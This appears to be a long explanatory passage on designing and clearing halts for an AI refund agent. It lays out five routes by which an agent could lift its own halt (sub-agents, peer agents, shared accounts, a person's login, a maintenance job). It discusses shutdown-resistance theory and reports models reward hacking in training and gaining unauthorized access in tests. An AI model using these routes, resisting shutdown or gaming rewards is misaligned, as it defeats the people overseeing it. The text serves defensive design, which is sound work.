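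According to OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout*, someone else may remove a worker's lock only when that worker is absent, and the employer must already have written a procedure for this and trained people in it. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure that they know the lock is gone before they start work again.

The last of these steps is easy to overlook in an office. In a factory, a worker who believes the machine is still locked may reach into it. Similarly, an officer at the shop who returns from lunch believing the agent is still halted may keep paying urgent claims by hand while the agent pays the same customers.

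The shop can adopt the procedure almost unchanged. If the officer doesn't answer within, say, 30 minutes, a deputy from the same department may take over, and the service records the attempts to reach the officer. OSHA also requires an orderly transfer of protection between shifts, so an officer going off shift should hand H-1042 to a named colleague, so that the night shift seldom needs the absence procedure.

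The factory rule doesn't fit every halt. A clerk who pressed the wall button may not know whether the fault is gone, and possibly nobody knows which clerk pressed it. The monitor can't check whether its own alarm was false. In these cases, the safety officer on duty should become the owner of the halt as soon as the agent has stopped.

### The exchange's consent

Some exchanges separate the power to stop from the power to restart. Nasdaq GEMX, a US options exchange, has a kill switch that lets a member firm cancel all its own orders. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2019), the firm can't enter new orders until it asks the exchange verbally and exchange staff set an indicator that lets it back in. The exchange then notifies the firm and the company responsible for settling its trades.

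Requiring exchange staff to consent to a restart protects against a trader who halts in a panic and restarts ten minutes later, still panicking. It also means that someone who isn't accountable for the firm's results that day reviews the restart. But exchange staff may know little about what went wrong inside the firm, so their consent mostly confirms that a responsible person has asked and that the market is ready.

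The arrangement also works when a halt is triggered automatically. Nasdaq has a separate switch for stock trading that disables a firm's order ports and cancels its open orders when the value of its trades exceeds a limit the firm has set. A firm could be strongly tempted on a bad day to raise a limit it chose under calmer conditions, which is an argument for involving someone else before trading restarts.

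The shop should not copy the verbal request. Software can now imitate a voice convincingly, and a caller who knows the firm's name and the time of the halt may sound like the right person. The shop can accept a phone call as a request to begin the procedure, but both clearers must still sign.

The two precedents combine well if two people must clear a halt together. One should know the reason for the halt, as the factory rule requires, and the other should have no stake in ending it, as at the exchange. For H-1042, the safety officer who imposed the halt, or a deputy, would clear it with someone from outside the refunds department. The refunds manager can ask and argue for clearing the halt, but should not be one of the two, for the same reason that the manager can't block a halt.

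### Lost keys and former staff

A clearer will eventually lose a security key. If two of the five lose theirs in the same week, at least two of the remaining three will be available only 78% of the time. Each clearer should therefore have two keys from the start, one to carry and one in a safe at the office.

Disabling a lost key should be as easy as triggering a halt, because it only takes power away, and after a mistaken report the shop only has to replace the key. Issuing a new key gives someone the power to clear a halt, so it needs as much care as clearing one. The employee should collect the new key in person from two colleagues who know them. If the help desk will issue a key to anyone who phones with an employee number and a date of birth, anyone who knows those two facts can get the power to clear a halt, and the security keys add no protection.

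Under OSHA's lockout rule, locks "shall not be used for other purposes", and the shop should apply this to its signing keys. An officer who also uses the key to log in to email and approve expenses will press it dozens of times a day without thinking. A separate key in a distinctive colour makes a request to clear a halt feel unusual.

Staff who leave or change jobs may still be able to clear a halt. NIST's catalogue notes that when an organization removes somebody from a group, the system may not withdraw their access until they next try to use it. If the clearing service reads the list of clearers only at login, an officer dismissed at 10:00 could still sign a clear at 11:00 in a session that was already open. The service should read the list again when the signature arrives.

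### Emergency access

Some organizations want a way to bypass the procedure when nobody can complete it. NIST's catalogue includes an audited override, which an organization may need, for example, when there is a threat to human life or an event threatens its ability to carry out critical work. The organization defines in advance the only conditions under which the override may be used and the roles that may use it. In its entry on dual authorization, NIST also asks organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

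The refund agent doesn't meet that description. If staff halt it at three in the morning and the clearers arrive at eight, up to 27,000 refunds will be late, at a cost of one dollar each. Clearing the halt wrongly and letting the agent run for an hour could cost $1.08 million. Waiting is cheaper if there is more than a 2.5% chance that the agent is still faulty or that the person asking for the clear is a thief. A message saying that the agent must restart immediately should make staff more suspicious.

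The case for an emergency route is stronger at the vaccine warehouse, but even there, people usually need to restore cooling, which may not require the agent. An emergency route that gives people control of the equipment is much safer than one that returns control to an agent somebody had reason to stop.

If an organization does need an emergency clear, it can limit the damage. One person could use a key kept in a safe in a sealed envelope, so that a broken seal shows somebody opened it. The key should work for only one halt, and everyone authorized to clear halts should be alerted immediately. A second person should review the decision within hours. The agent might also return with reduced powers, such as issuing refunds of up to $20. Staff should then replace the key and the seal.

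If people routinely use the emergency route, say every month, the organization either has too few people who can clear a halt or has a normal procedure that takes too long. It should fix the cause before an intruder notices how casually everyone treats the emergency envelope.

### Halts that expire

If a halt ends automatically after, say, 24 hours, it is cleared without authenticating anyone. Expiry bypasses the security key, the reason and the second person, so an intruder who can't forge any of these can wait for the halt to expire or change the server's clock. Automatic expiry is tempting because people forget halts. For example, an engineer stops the refund agent on Friday and goes on holiday, and by Monday nobody remembers why it isn't working.

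Even if an authenticated person chose the 24-hour limit, they did so at 09:00 on Tuesday, without knowing what investigators would find by 09:00 on Wednesday. If H-1043 expires while the finance staff are still tracing the unfamiliar bank account, the halt ends without their approval. Because a timer is a machine, a halt that it can end is not a human veto. In a system without a separate resume step, payments would also restart at once.

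Sato's draft shows how a designer can restrict timers without abolishing them. An organization may choose automatic approval for when a person doesn't answer in time, but this can't override a policy that would refuse the action, and the draft forbids it for actions the organization has classed as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the component may only suspend the work or end the session, and it suspends by default. A refund agent's operator would have to class refunds as high-value to get all of these protections.

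A halt can also be set to expire by accident. Some storage systems, suited to temporary data such as shopping baskets, delete entries after a set time by default. An engineer who stores the halt record in one for its speed may not notice the setting until a halt disappears.

A halt can reasonably end on a schedule when its cause is scheduled. If the payment provider closes for maintenance from 01:00 to 03:00, the agent can stop and restart at those times, because nobody suspects a fault. A pause the monitor imposes could also expire, provided the monitor would impose it again, but each expiry could let through another minute of bad refunds.

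For every other halt, the timer should send a reminder and change nothing. The service can remind the owner of H-1042 after 24 hours, and the owner's manager after 48 hours, to check whether the halt is still needed. These reminders are useful because a forgotten halt at full demand costs the shop up to $129,600 a day in late refunds. The gateway keeps refusing payments until two people sign.

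## Keeping an agent from clearing its own halt

The two signatures keep outsiders from clearing H-1042, but the refund agent is already on the shop's network, with a valid credential and a queue of refunds that the halt prevents it from paying. When the gateway returns "refused: halt H-1042 is active", the model's next output may well be a command to lift the halt.

### The rule

A clear is valid only if the principal making it is a human who holds the clearing role for that halt and is not acting for the halted agent. The clearing service can apply the rule in three steps:

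1. It looks up the principal in the shop's register of identities and refuses the request unless the entry reads "human".
2. It checks that this person's clearing role covers this halt.
3. It refuses any request that came through an agent, and demands proof that the person made the request themselves.

No role or approval can override a refusal at any step. Similarly, under Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems should have constraints that they cannot override themselves.

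Authentication alone can't keep the refund agent from clearing its own halt, because the agent presents a valid credential and the service correctly identifies it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) leaves it to separate policies to limit what an authenticated principal may do.

A role check may let the agent through as well. Suppose an engineer gave the agent the "operations" role so that it could correct order records, and a colleague later added permission to clear halts to that role for the operations staff. The agent can now clear halts, although nobody decided that it should. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, counts the abuse of inherited roles and delegation chains among the main risks for agents. The first step prevents this because it depends on the kind of principal and ignores roles.

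The register should list the people who may clear a halt, rather than the agents that may not. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this principle of basing access on permission rather than exclusion "fail-safe defaults". Levchenko (2017) reprints their reasoning in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. If somebody forgets to add a new officer to the list of people who may clear halts, the officer complains within the day, whereas a new agent left off a list of banned agents can clear halts without anybody noticing.

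A person must assign each principal's kind, human or machine, at enrolment, and no machine may change it. The service should treat a principal with no entry as a machine. It should never infer the kind from an account's name or from what the requester claims to be.

A weaker rule would forbid only the halted agent from clearing the halt. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, has a similar rule that nobody may publish a version they wrote, even if they are a reviewer. It enforces the rule in the interface that programs use to change a document's status, so bypassing the screen doesn't evade it. The shop should enforce its own rule in the same place, but should bar every machine from clearing a halt. ContextNest's rule only compares two identities, and the claims checker is a different principal from the refund agent, so each could clear the other's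 halt. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an industry analysis which warns that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

The stricter rule takes some staff time, because a person has to clear even an obviously mistaken halt. But someone would have to look at the halt anyway to establish that it was a mistake.

### Five ways around it

An agent that is not allowed to run the clear command may still run it through another principal, or end the halt without using the command. Each route needs its own access rule.

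| Route | Access rule | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent of the halted agent | Nobody may pass on the permission to clear a halt | A permission that the system cannot delegate |
| A peer agent | No machine may clear a halt, whoever asks it to | A separate identity for each agent, registered as a machine |
| A shared service account | An account with more than one user may not clear a halt | A separate identity for each person and program |
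| A person's login | A request that passed through an agent is not that person's clear | Tokens that name both person and agent, and a signature that needs the person's touch |
| The settings or storage behind the halt | No agent may change anything that determines whether the gateway applies a halt | Read-only access, and human approval of each exact change |

**Sub-agents.** Saltzer and Schroeder call it propagation when an authorized principal authorizes another. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, lets an agent grant permissions to its children but never to itself, and a child's initial permissions can't exceed its parent's. The refund agent can't clear halts, so it can't create a sub-agent that can.

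The shop also has to stop people from delegating the permission to clear a halt. Otherwise a safety officer could hand it to an assistant program before going on holiday. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires that every step in a chain of agents have authority traceable to a human's grant. This works well for refunds but is too weak for clearing a halt. Everything the refund agent does traces back to the manager who deployed it, so the agent could clear its own halt and still meet the requirement. The person clearing a halt should contact the clearing service directly, with no agents in between.

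A halt can miss a sub-agent, leaving what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls an orphaned instance. Denial by kind still prevents that sub-agent from clearing the halt, even when no record connects it to the refund agent.

**Peer agents.** The claims checker is unlikely to question a message from the refund agent saying "please clear H-1042". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that developers don't generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) forbids agents from using another tool or agent to get around a denial, and has software outside the model recheck permissions at each handoff. For clears, that software is the clearing service, which refuses requests from either agent.

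**Shared accounts.** Suppose two engineers, a nightly reporting script and the refund agent all log in as "ops-service". When ops-service asks to clear a halt, the register can't show whether a human is asking. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", but a shared account makes it impossible to hold anyone accountable. Shostack's *Star Wars and Least Common Mechanism* quotes another of their principles, which is to minimize any mechanism that several users share and all depend on, because it may let information pass between them. The same reasoning applies to a shared account because it lets permissions pass between its users. The shop should give each user of ops-service a separate identity and, until then, register the account as a machine.

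**A person's login** is a harder route to close. Suppose the safety officer has an assistant agent that reads email and operates the officer's browser. The refund agent emails the officer to ask for its halt to be cleared. The assistant reads the message, opens the dashboard, where the officer is already logged in, and clicks "clear". Every record then shows that the officer cleared the halt. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate their users in this way and that outside services can't tell the agent from the user.

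The standard remedy is a token that names both the user and the agent. As *AI Identity* explains, the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token with separate fields for the user and the agent. If that agent calls a second agent, the server adds another layer, so the token records the whole chain. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway that works this way. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a separate delegation token, which the user signs and can set to expire. The service that clears halts can refuse delegation tokens and any token that names an agent.

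However, an empty agent field doesn't prove that a human made the request. An assistant that reuses the officer's own token, or clicks in the officer's browser, also leaves the field empty. Even when the officer is logged in, every clear must therefore carry a fresh signature from a security key that the officer has to touch. The assistant can prepare everything up to that point, but it can't physically touch the key.

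An agent that can edit the halt record can clear its own halt without using the clear command. It could also change the register to list itself as "human", add a name to the list of clearers, restore an old backup, or install a version of the gateway that skips the check. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, also in Levchenko's slides, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, the last of which builders tend to forget.

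Most agents can manage with read-only access, and the refund agent needs to see only whether it is halted, not why.

An agent that writes the gateway's software is a harder case, because editing is its job. In *L3M*, an agent may edit a build file, which contains the instructions for assembling a program, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash, a fingerprint computed from the exact bytes that the person read, so any later edit cancels it. The shop could require such an approval for the gateway's code and settings, and refuse to run any version without one. Approving a change should require the same two people as clearing a halt, because a bad change can end one.

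Those two people need to understand what they are approving, which is easier if the program is short. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms simple enough to inspect line by line. They reasoned that ordinary use doesn't reveal a flaw in access control, because ordinary users don't attempt improper access.

### The confused deputy

A program can clear a halt on an agent's behalf without malfunctioning, even if nobody gave the agent permission. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" of how this happens, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold computer time.

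Tymshare's customers used a compiler that kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

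Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's permission to write the debugging output, but no way to specify which it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have protected the next sensitive file somebody added. Tymshare gave programs a command for choosing between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

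Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and grants access to it. The customer would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file. Since the customer has no ticket for the billing file, the compiler could not overwrite it on the customer's behalf.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the condition using R, the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who has none, so (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. For a halt, the refund agent takes the place of the user, and a maintenance program that accepts its requests takes the place of the agent. If (maintenance program, halt setting) is in R but (refund agent, halt setting) is not, the program can become a confused deputy by changing the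 setting for the refund agent.

Agents make the problem worse because they take in instructions and data as the same kind of text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces an example in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own authority was read-only, and the finance agent pays using a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent but can't detect that the request came from an email. A clearing service would have the same limitation, so the shop shouldn't rely on a deputy to recognize bad requests. It is safer to give no program that takes requests from agents any power over a halt.

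### A permission table with a fault in it

Suppose the shop's engineers have drawn up these permissions. The table leaves out triggering a halt, which is not where the fault lies.

| Principal | Kind | Halt status | Clear a halt | Gateway settings | Maintenance jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Machine | Read | No | No access | Submit |
| Claims checker | Machine | Read | No | No access | No access |
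| Monitor | Machine | Read | No | Read | No access |
| Maintenance service | Machine | Read | No | Read and change | Run |
| Platform engineer | Human | Read | No | Read and change | Submit |
| Safety officer | Human | Read | Yes, with a second person | Read | No access |

The column for clearing a halt correctly lists "no" for every machine, and the refund agent can't change the gateway's settings directly. But it can submit maintenance jobs, which it uses to retry failed refunds. Each job is a short script that the maintenance service runs with the service's own permissions, which include changing the gateway's settings. One of those settings is the list of agents whose halts the gateway enforces. If a job removed the refund agent from that list, the gateway would stop enforcing its halt.

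The refund agent could therefore submit a job that removes its own name from the list. The halt record and the safety officer's screen would still show H-1042 as active while the gateway paid out up to $18,000 a minute. The agent might do this while trying to fix what appears in its logs as a configuration error.

To find such faults, the shop has to list, for each principal, the others that principal can cause to act by submitting a job, sending an instruction, editing their code or reading their credentials. It then adds their permissions to the principal's own and repeats the process until nothing changes. In the first round, the refund agent gains the maintenance service's permissions, including the power to change the settings, so it can end a halt despite the "no" in its own row. An engineer can do this by hand for six principals, but a company with hundreds would need software.

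The repair is to split the maintenance service in two. A retry service accepts only an order number and can only send the gateway a request to retry that refund. A settings service accepts only changes that people have approved. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, that every program should have only the permissions it needs. Hardy's remedy would also work, because a job would run only with tickets that the refund agent supplied, and the agent has none for the settings.

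A second, smaller fault in the table is that the platform engineer can change the gateway's settings alone, which amounts to clearing a halt without the second person. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend two keys held by different people so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the keys protect. Changes to the gateway's settings need the two-person rule as well.

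### Would a well-designed agent leave the switch alone?

These precautions would matter less if engineers could build an agent that had no reason to lift its own halt. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when that would be the case. Their model has a human and a robot, and the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human. It is considering an action but is uncertain how much the human would value it. It has three options:

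- act at once, bypassing the human;
- tell the human what it would like to do, and wait while the human either allows the action or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the true value allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot's next best option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so waiting gains 6. The robot benefits from leaving the switch alone because a veto is evidence that the action was bad.

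Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the human making an informed choice. If the human tossed a coin instead, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can become a loss if the human makes mistakes. The table assumes that the erring human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which humans err less often when more is at stake.)

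| Robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the first row, waiting remains the best option until the human errs about 43% of the time. In the second, acting at once becomes better at an error rate just under 10%. In the third, any wrongful veto is a pure loss. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child a big red off switch.

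Later papers complicate this result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when humans are imperfectly rational, a robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a robot who each have information the other lacks, and finds that giving either one more information can make the robot defer less. A builder therefore can't assume that giving the agent or the safety officer more information makes the switch safer.

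For the refund agent, asking for the halt to be cleared corresponds to waiting, and clearing it without asking corresponds to acting at once. The shop's policy gives the agent a reason to doubt the halt, because staff halt it at a 10% chance of a fault, where halting and carrying on cost the same on average. Suppose an agent that shared the shop's goals put the chance at 1%. It would calculate that staying halted would cost an average of 0.99 × $2,000 = $1,980 and carrying on would cost 0.01 × $18,000 = $180, so it would lift the halt for the shop's benefit.

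That 1% comes from the program that may be faulty. If the check on order numbers is broken, the agent classifies bad claims as valid, and the same fault leads it to pay them and to rate itself as healthy. The game doesn't solve this problem, because even a robot that pursues the human's interests acts on its own beliefs.

### Thornley's theorems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a robot that wants what the human wants. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) agrees that such an agent would shut down on request, but notes that it has so far proved difficult to build agents that always do what people want. Thornley instead asks how an agent with ordinary goals would treat a shutdown button. In this analysis, saying that an agent prefers something means only that it acts as if it does.

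The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause somebody to press it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent it. Trying to prevent a press then raises the agent's chance of staying on from 50% to 90%. Thornley's First Theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause one. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering, not about interfering in itself.

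The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run may be short, ending in an early shutdown, or long, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts in runs of the same length, and its preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence the button.

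According to the Third Theorem, an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will sometimes also give up something now to control the button later. More patient agents will give up more for that control, which is awkward for builders because patience also makes an agent useful.

Training the agent to dislike touching the button would break the condition about not caring, but Thornley doubts that this can provide real assurance. "Interfering with the button" is a complicated concept, and engineers can't yet predict or explain the behaviour of trained models well enough to know that the dislike is sufficiently broad and strong. For the refund agent, the dislike would have to cover the maintenance job as well as the clear command. Thornley is instead exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which, for some pairs of outcomes, neither prefer one nor regard the two as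 equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses the same problem, with the goal of making an agent's ranking of tasks independent of its ranking of being on or off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried. An agent might prefer to keep working and still prefer to stop once somebody tells it to, just as his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when asked. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a model's performance, so builders should find out how much agents resist shutdown before adopting them. He mainly criticizes the use of the shutdown problem in arguments about human extinction, which need much stronger assumptions than concerns about an agent that handles refunds.

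In controlled experiments, some models have interfered with a shutdown, but Financial Express cautions that these results don't show that a model would defeat a properly designed mechanism in real use.

The shop can build a sound halt without knowing who is right. Thornley mentions MuZero, a game-playing program that can't prevent people from shutting it down, so its goals, if it has any, don't matter. The access rules aim to put the refund agent in the same position. They don't make the agent worse at paying refunds, so Thorstad's objection about lost performance doesn't apply to them. Training an agent to accept a halt is still worthwhile as a second barrier, because the shop's permission table may not block every route to clearing the halt.

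### Letting an agent ask

An agent that is banned from clearing its own halt can still be allowed to report to staff. In the off-switch game, the robot's best option is often to tell the human what it would like to do and wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the robot and the human may have different information. The refund agent may have records that staff would want to know about, showing that 212 customers have waited longer than the shop promised, or that a halt meant for one conversation has stopped all three workers.

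An agent may also be less likely to clear its own halt if it has an official way to request a review. An agent that receives only an error message may look for the setting that caused it. If the message ends with "you may send one request for review", the agent has a permitted next step. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* similarly requires each denied action to lead to a stop or to an escalation path set in advance.

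An agent's request to clear its halt is poor evidence that the agent is healthy. Suppose a healthy agent asks for its halt to be cleared 95% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time, because both have a queue to empty. If staff thought there was a 50% chance of a fault before the request, the request should lower their estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475), or 48.6%. A list of the disputed claims is much better evidence, because staff can compare it with order records that the agent can't edit.

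Requests also give the agent a way to influence the people who decide. It could send hundreds of them, address the clearer it has found most agreeable, or describe the waiting customers in heartrending detail. It need not intend to manipulate anyone, since a model that writes persuasive emails to customers will probably write persuasive requests too. The shop can limit this with a few restrictions:

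- The agent may add one request to each halt, through a tool that can do nothing else.
- The request goes to whoever is on duty, and the agent can't choose the recipient.
- The page labels the text as the agent's and keeps it apart from the halt record that staff wrote.
- The request contains no button or link that clears the halt.

Suppose the safety officer finds the agent's request to clear its halt convincing and signs it. The clear is valid if the officer checked the facts and made the decision, even though the agent recommended it. A rule against clearing any halt that the agent wanted cleared would keep the agent halted forever. But if the officer signs whatever the agent recommends, the agent is in effect clearing its own halt. Software can't distinguish the two cases, because the signature is the same.

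The two-person rule helps if only one of the clearers sees the agent's request. That person can follow up what the agent reports. The other works only from the halt record and the shop's own data, and so has an independent view if the agent's account misleads the first. If both saw the request, the agent could persuade them both with the same text.

The shop might have a second model check the request first. *L3M* does something similar for risky actions, where one model proposes an action and another, which has no tools, judges it. The check could save the officer some reading by catching claims that don't match the records. But the second model reads the same persuasive text and may share the first one's weaknesses, so its verdict should go to the officer as advice and never count as one of the two approvals.

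## Returning a halted agent to work

Once the clearers have signed for both H-1042 and H-1043, the refund agent is in the cleared state. The gateway still blocks the agent's refunds, and someone has to decide when and how to restart it.

### Permission first, then the restart

An agent needs a separate restart for the same reason as a machine under ISO 13850, and also because clearing a halt and resuming work require different judgments. The clearers judge whether the danger that led to the halt has passed. The refunds manager, who resumes the agent, has to know whether the queue is in order, the new credentials work and someone is free to watch the first hour. If the clearers sign at 11 pm, the manager may not be ready until morning. The manager can be allowed to resume the agent without being allowed to clear a halt, because resuming only uses permission that the clearers have already given.

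MuleSoft combines the two steps in a single "Restore", which returns the agent to its exact state before the halt, with no manual data repair. MuleSoft argues that people will halt agents sooner if recovering from a false alarm takes a few seconds instead of a weekend of cleanup. That is a good argument when the alarm is false, but if the agent really was faulty, Restore brings back the state that led someone to halt it, which may include a manipulated conversation or a queue of bad refunds.

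It is better to restore the agent to a point before the fault began. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discarded three days of training, continued from a copy saved before the model learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning it again. The shop can likewise restore earlier versions of its agent's prompt, settings and memory, but it can't reverse the refunds.

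### Before anyone presses "resume"

Some of the work below starts during the halt, because the people who clear it need to know what caused it. All of the work should be finished before the agent restarts, and the resume button can stay disabled until a named person has confirmed each item.

The shop should first copy the prompt, the settings, the conversations and the gateway's records to storage that the agent can't edit, and note the exact version of the model.

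Staff can then look for the cause by replaying disputed claims on a copy of the agent that has no payment credential, changing one thing at a time. If the copy approves a claim without an order number under the old check but rejects it under the repaired one, the old check was probably at fault. Staff need to reproduce the fault to know that they have repaired it.

The people investigating a halt should keep looking after they find the first cause. When Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, the immediate cause was an internet connection that a testing partner had left open by mistake. But Anthropic also found that the prompt wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and that the models would take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. Closing the connection alone would not have fixed either problem.

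The list of effects has to go back to when the fault began, not just to the halt. If the order-number check broke at 08:20 and staff halted the agent at 09:00, it could have issued 3,600 refunds in between. Staff should sort these refunds into correct, wrong but recoverable, and lost. They also need to list any promises the agent made by email and any claims staff paid by hand during the halt.

The shop should then revoke the old credentials, which somebody may have copied, and issue new ones. Each worker should start with a new conversation, because the old one may still contain the text that misled the model.

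The shop should write down what will halt the agent again, because people who have waited all day for a restart will be tempted to excuse the first bad refund. The conditions might be a refund without an order number, a payment to the bank account that worried the finance staff, or a monitor that stops reporting for more than a minute.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful default for unclear cases. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary in the company's research, OpenAI expects the on-call teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The refund agent needs a much shorter limit because, at full speed, it could pay out $540,000 in that time.

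### Four hundred stale refunds

Suppose 400 refund requests, averaging $100 each, were waiting in a queue when the halt began. The program that sends them to the gateway can send ten a second. The manager resumes the agent at 15:30, and 40 seconds later the shop has paid out $40,000. The workers' limit of 30 refunds a minute doesn't slow these payments, because the workers wrote the requests before the halt.

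The facts have changed since the workers wrote those requests:

| Requests | Situation at 15:30 | Wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | The customer is still owed the money | $0 |
| 60 | Staff paid the customer by hand during the halt | $6,000 |
| 45 | The claim has no order number | $4,500 |
| 15 | The parcel arrived and the customer withdrew the claim | $1,500 |

Several safeguards would miss the $12,000 in bad payments. Every refund is under the $200 limit. The agent would pass the check of current permissions that the AEGIS draft requires for queued actions, because it has permission again. The payment service detects a repeated request by its unique number, so it would not block a refund that staff have already paid by hand under a different number. The shop can prevent this by basing the number on the customer's claim, whoever pays it. The monitor checks only once a minute, so the whole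 batch may go through between two checks.

The shop should discard the requests, since they are decisions made by an agent that may have been faulty. It should keep the claims because they are customers' complaints and still need answers. After the restart, the repaired agent can reconsider each claim using the current records.

The gateway can enforce this with the version numbers in the halt log. Each worker stamps its requests with the latest version it has read. The resume is version 12, so the gateway rejects any request with a lower number, including those from forgotten scheduled jobs. If some customers can't wait, a person can re-approve their requests individually. At half a minute each, re-approving all 400 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

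### A staged return

Even with a clean queue, the repair may not have worked. The shop can limit the damage by returning the agent to work in stages:

| Stage | Workers | Largest refund | Human check | Most it can pay out | Ready for the next stage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | $20 | A person approves every refund | $40 a minute | 300 clean refunds |
| 2 | One | $20 | Staff read a random 300 afterwards | $600 a minute | 3,000 clean refunds |
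| 3 | One | $200 | Staff read a random 300 afterwards | $6,000 a minute | 3,000 clean refunds |
| 4 | Three | $200 | The shop's ordinary checks | $18,000 a minute | |

In the first two stages, staff handle every claim above $20. The first stage is based on the assumption that the reviewer approves two refunds a minute. A refund is clean if the order exists, the amount matches the order, the money goes to the customer's own account and the claim deserved payment. Software can check the first three conditions for every refund, but a person has to judge the last one.

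The numbers come from the formula (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which gives the chance of *n* clean refunds in a row if the agent makes an error in a fraction *q* of its refunds and the errors are independent. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean refunds is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an agent that faulty would rarely pass the first stage. At 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. Requiring about 3,000 clean refunds would reduce that to 5%.

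This also means that an agent that has always made a harmless mistake in one refund out of a thousand would almost never complete the second stage. The shop should therefore decide before the restart which errors will halt the agent again. An error of the kind that led to the first halt should, but a refund that is ten cents short should not.

The count must restart at each stage, because success with small refunds is weak evidence about large ones. Claims under $20, for example, may not require a photograph and may not attract fraudsters. The gateway can tighten the limits automatically, but two people must approve each loosening because it changes the gateway's settings.

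At full demand, the first three stages take just under six hours and delay about 25,000 refunds, which costs $25,000 at a dollar per delayed refund. If a surviving fault would run for an hour at full speed and cost $1.08 million, the stages are worthwhile when the chance that the repair failed is above about 2.3%. After an obvious false alarm, that chance is much lower, and the agent can go straight back to full speed.

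### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The organization running an agent can set its own conditions for restarting it. In June 2026, however, Anthropic had to satisfy the US government before it could restore two models.

On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. According to Perez, they diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations to use in defending computer systems.

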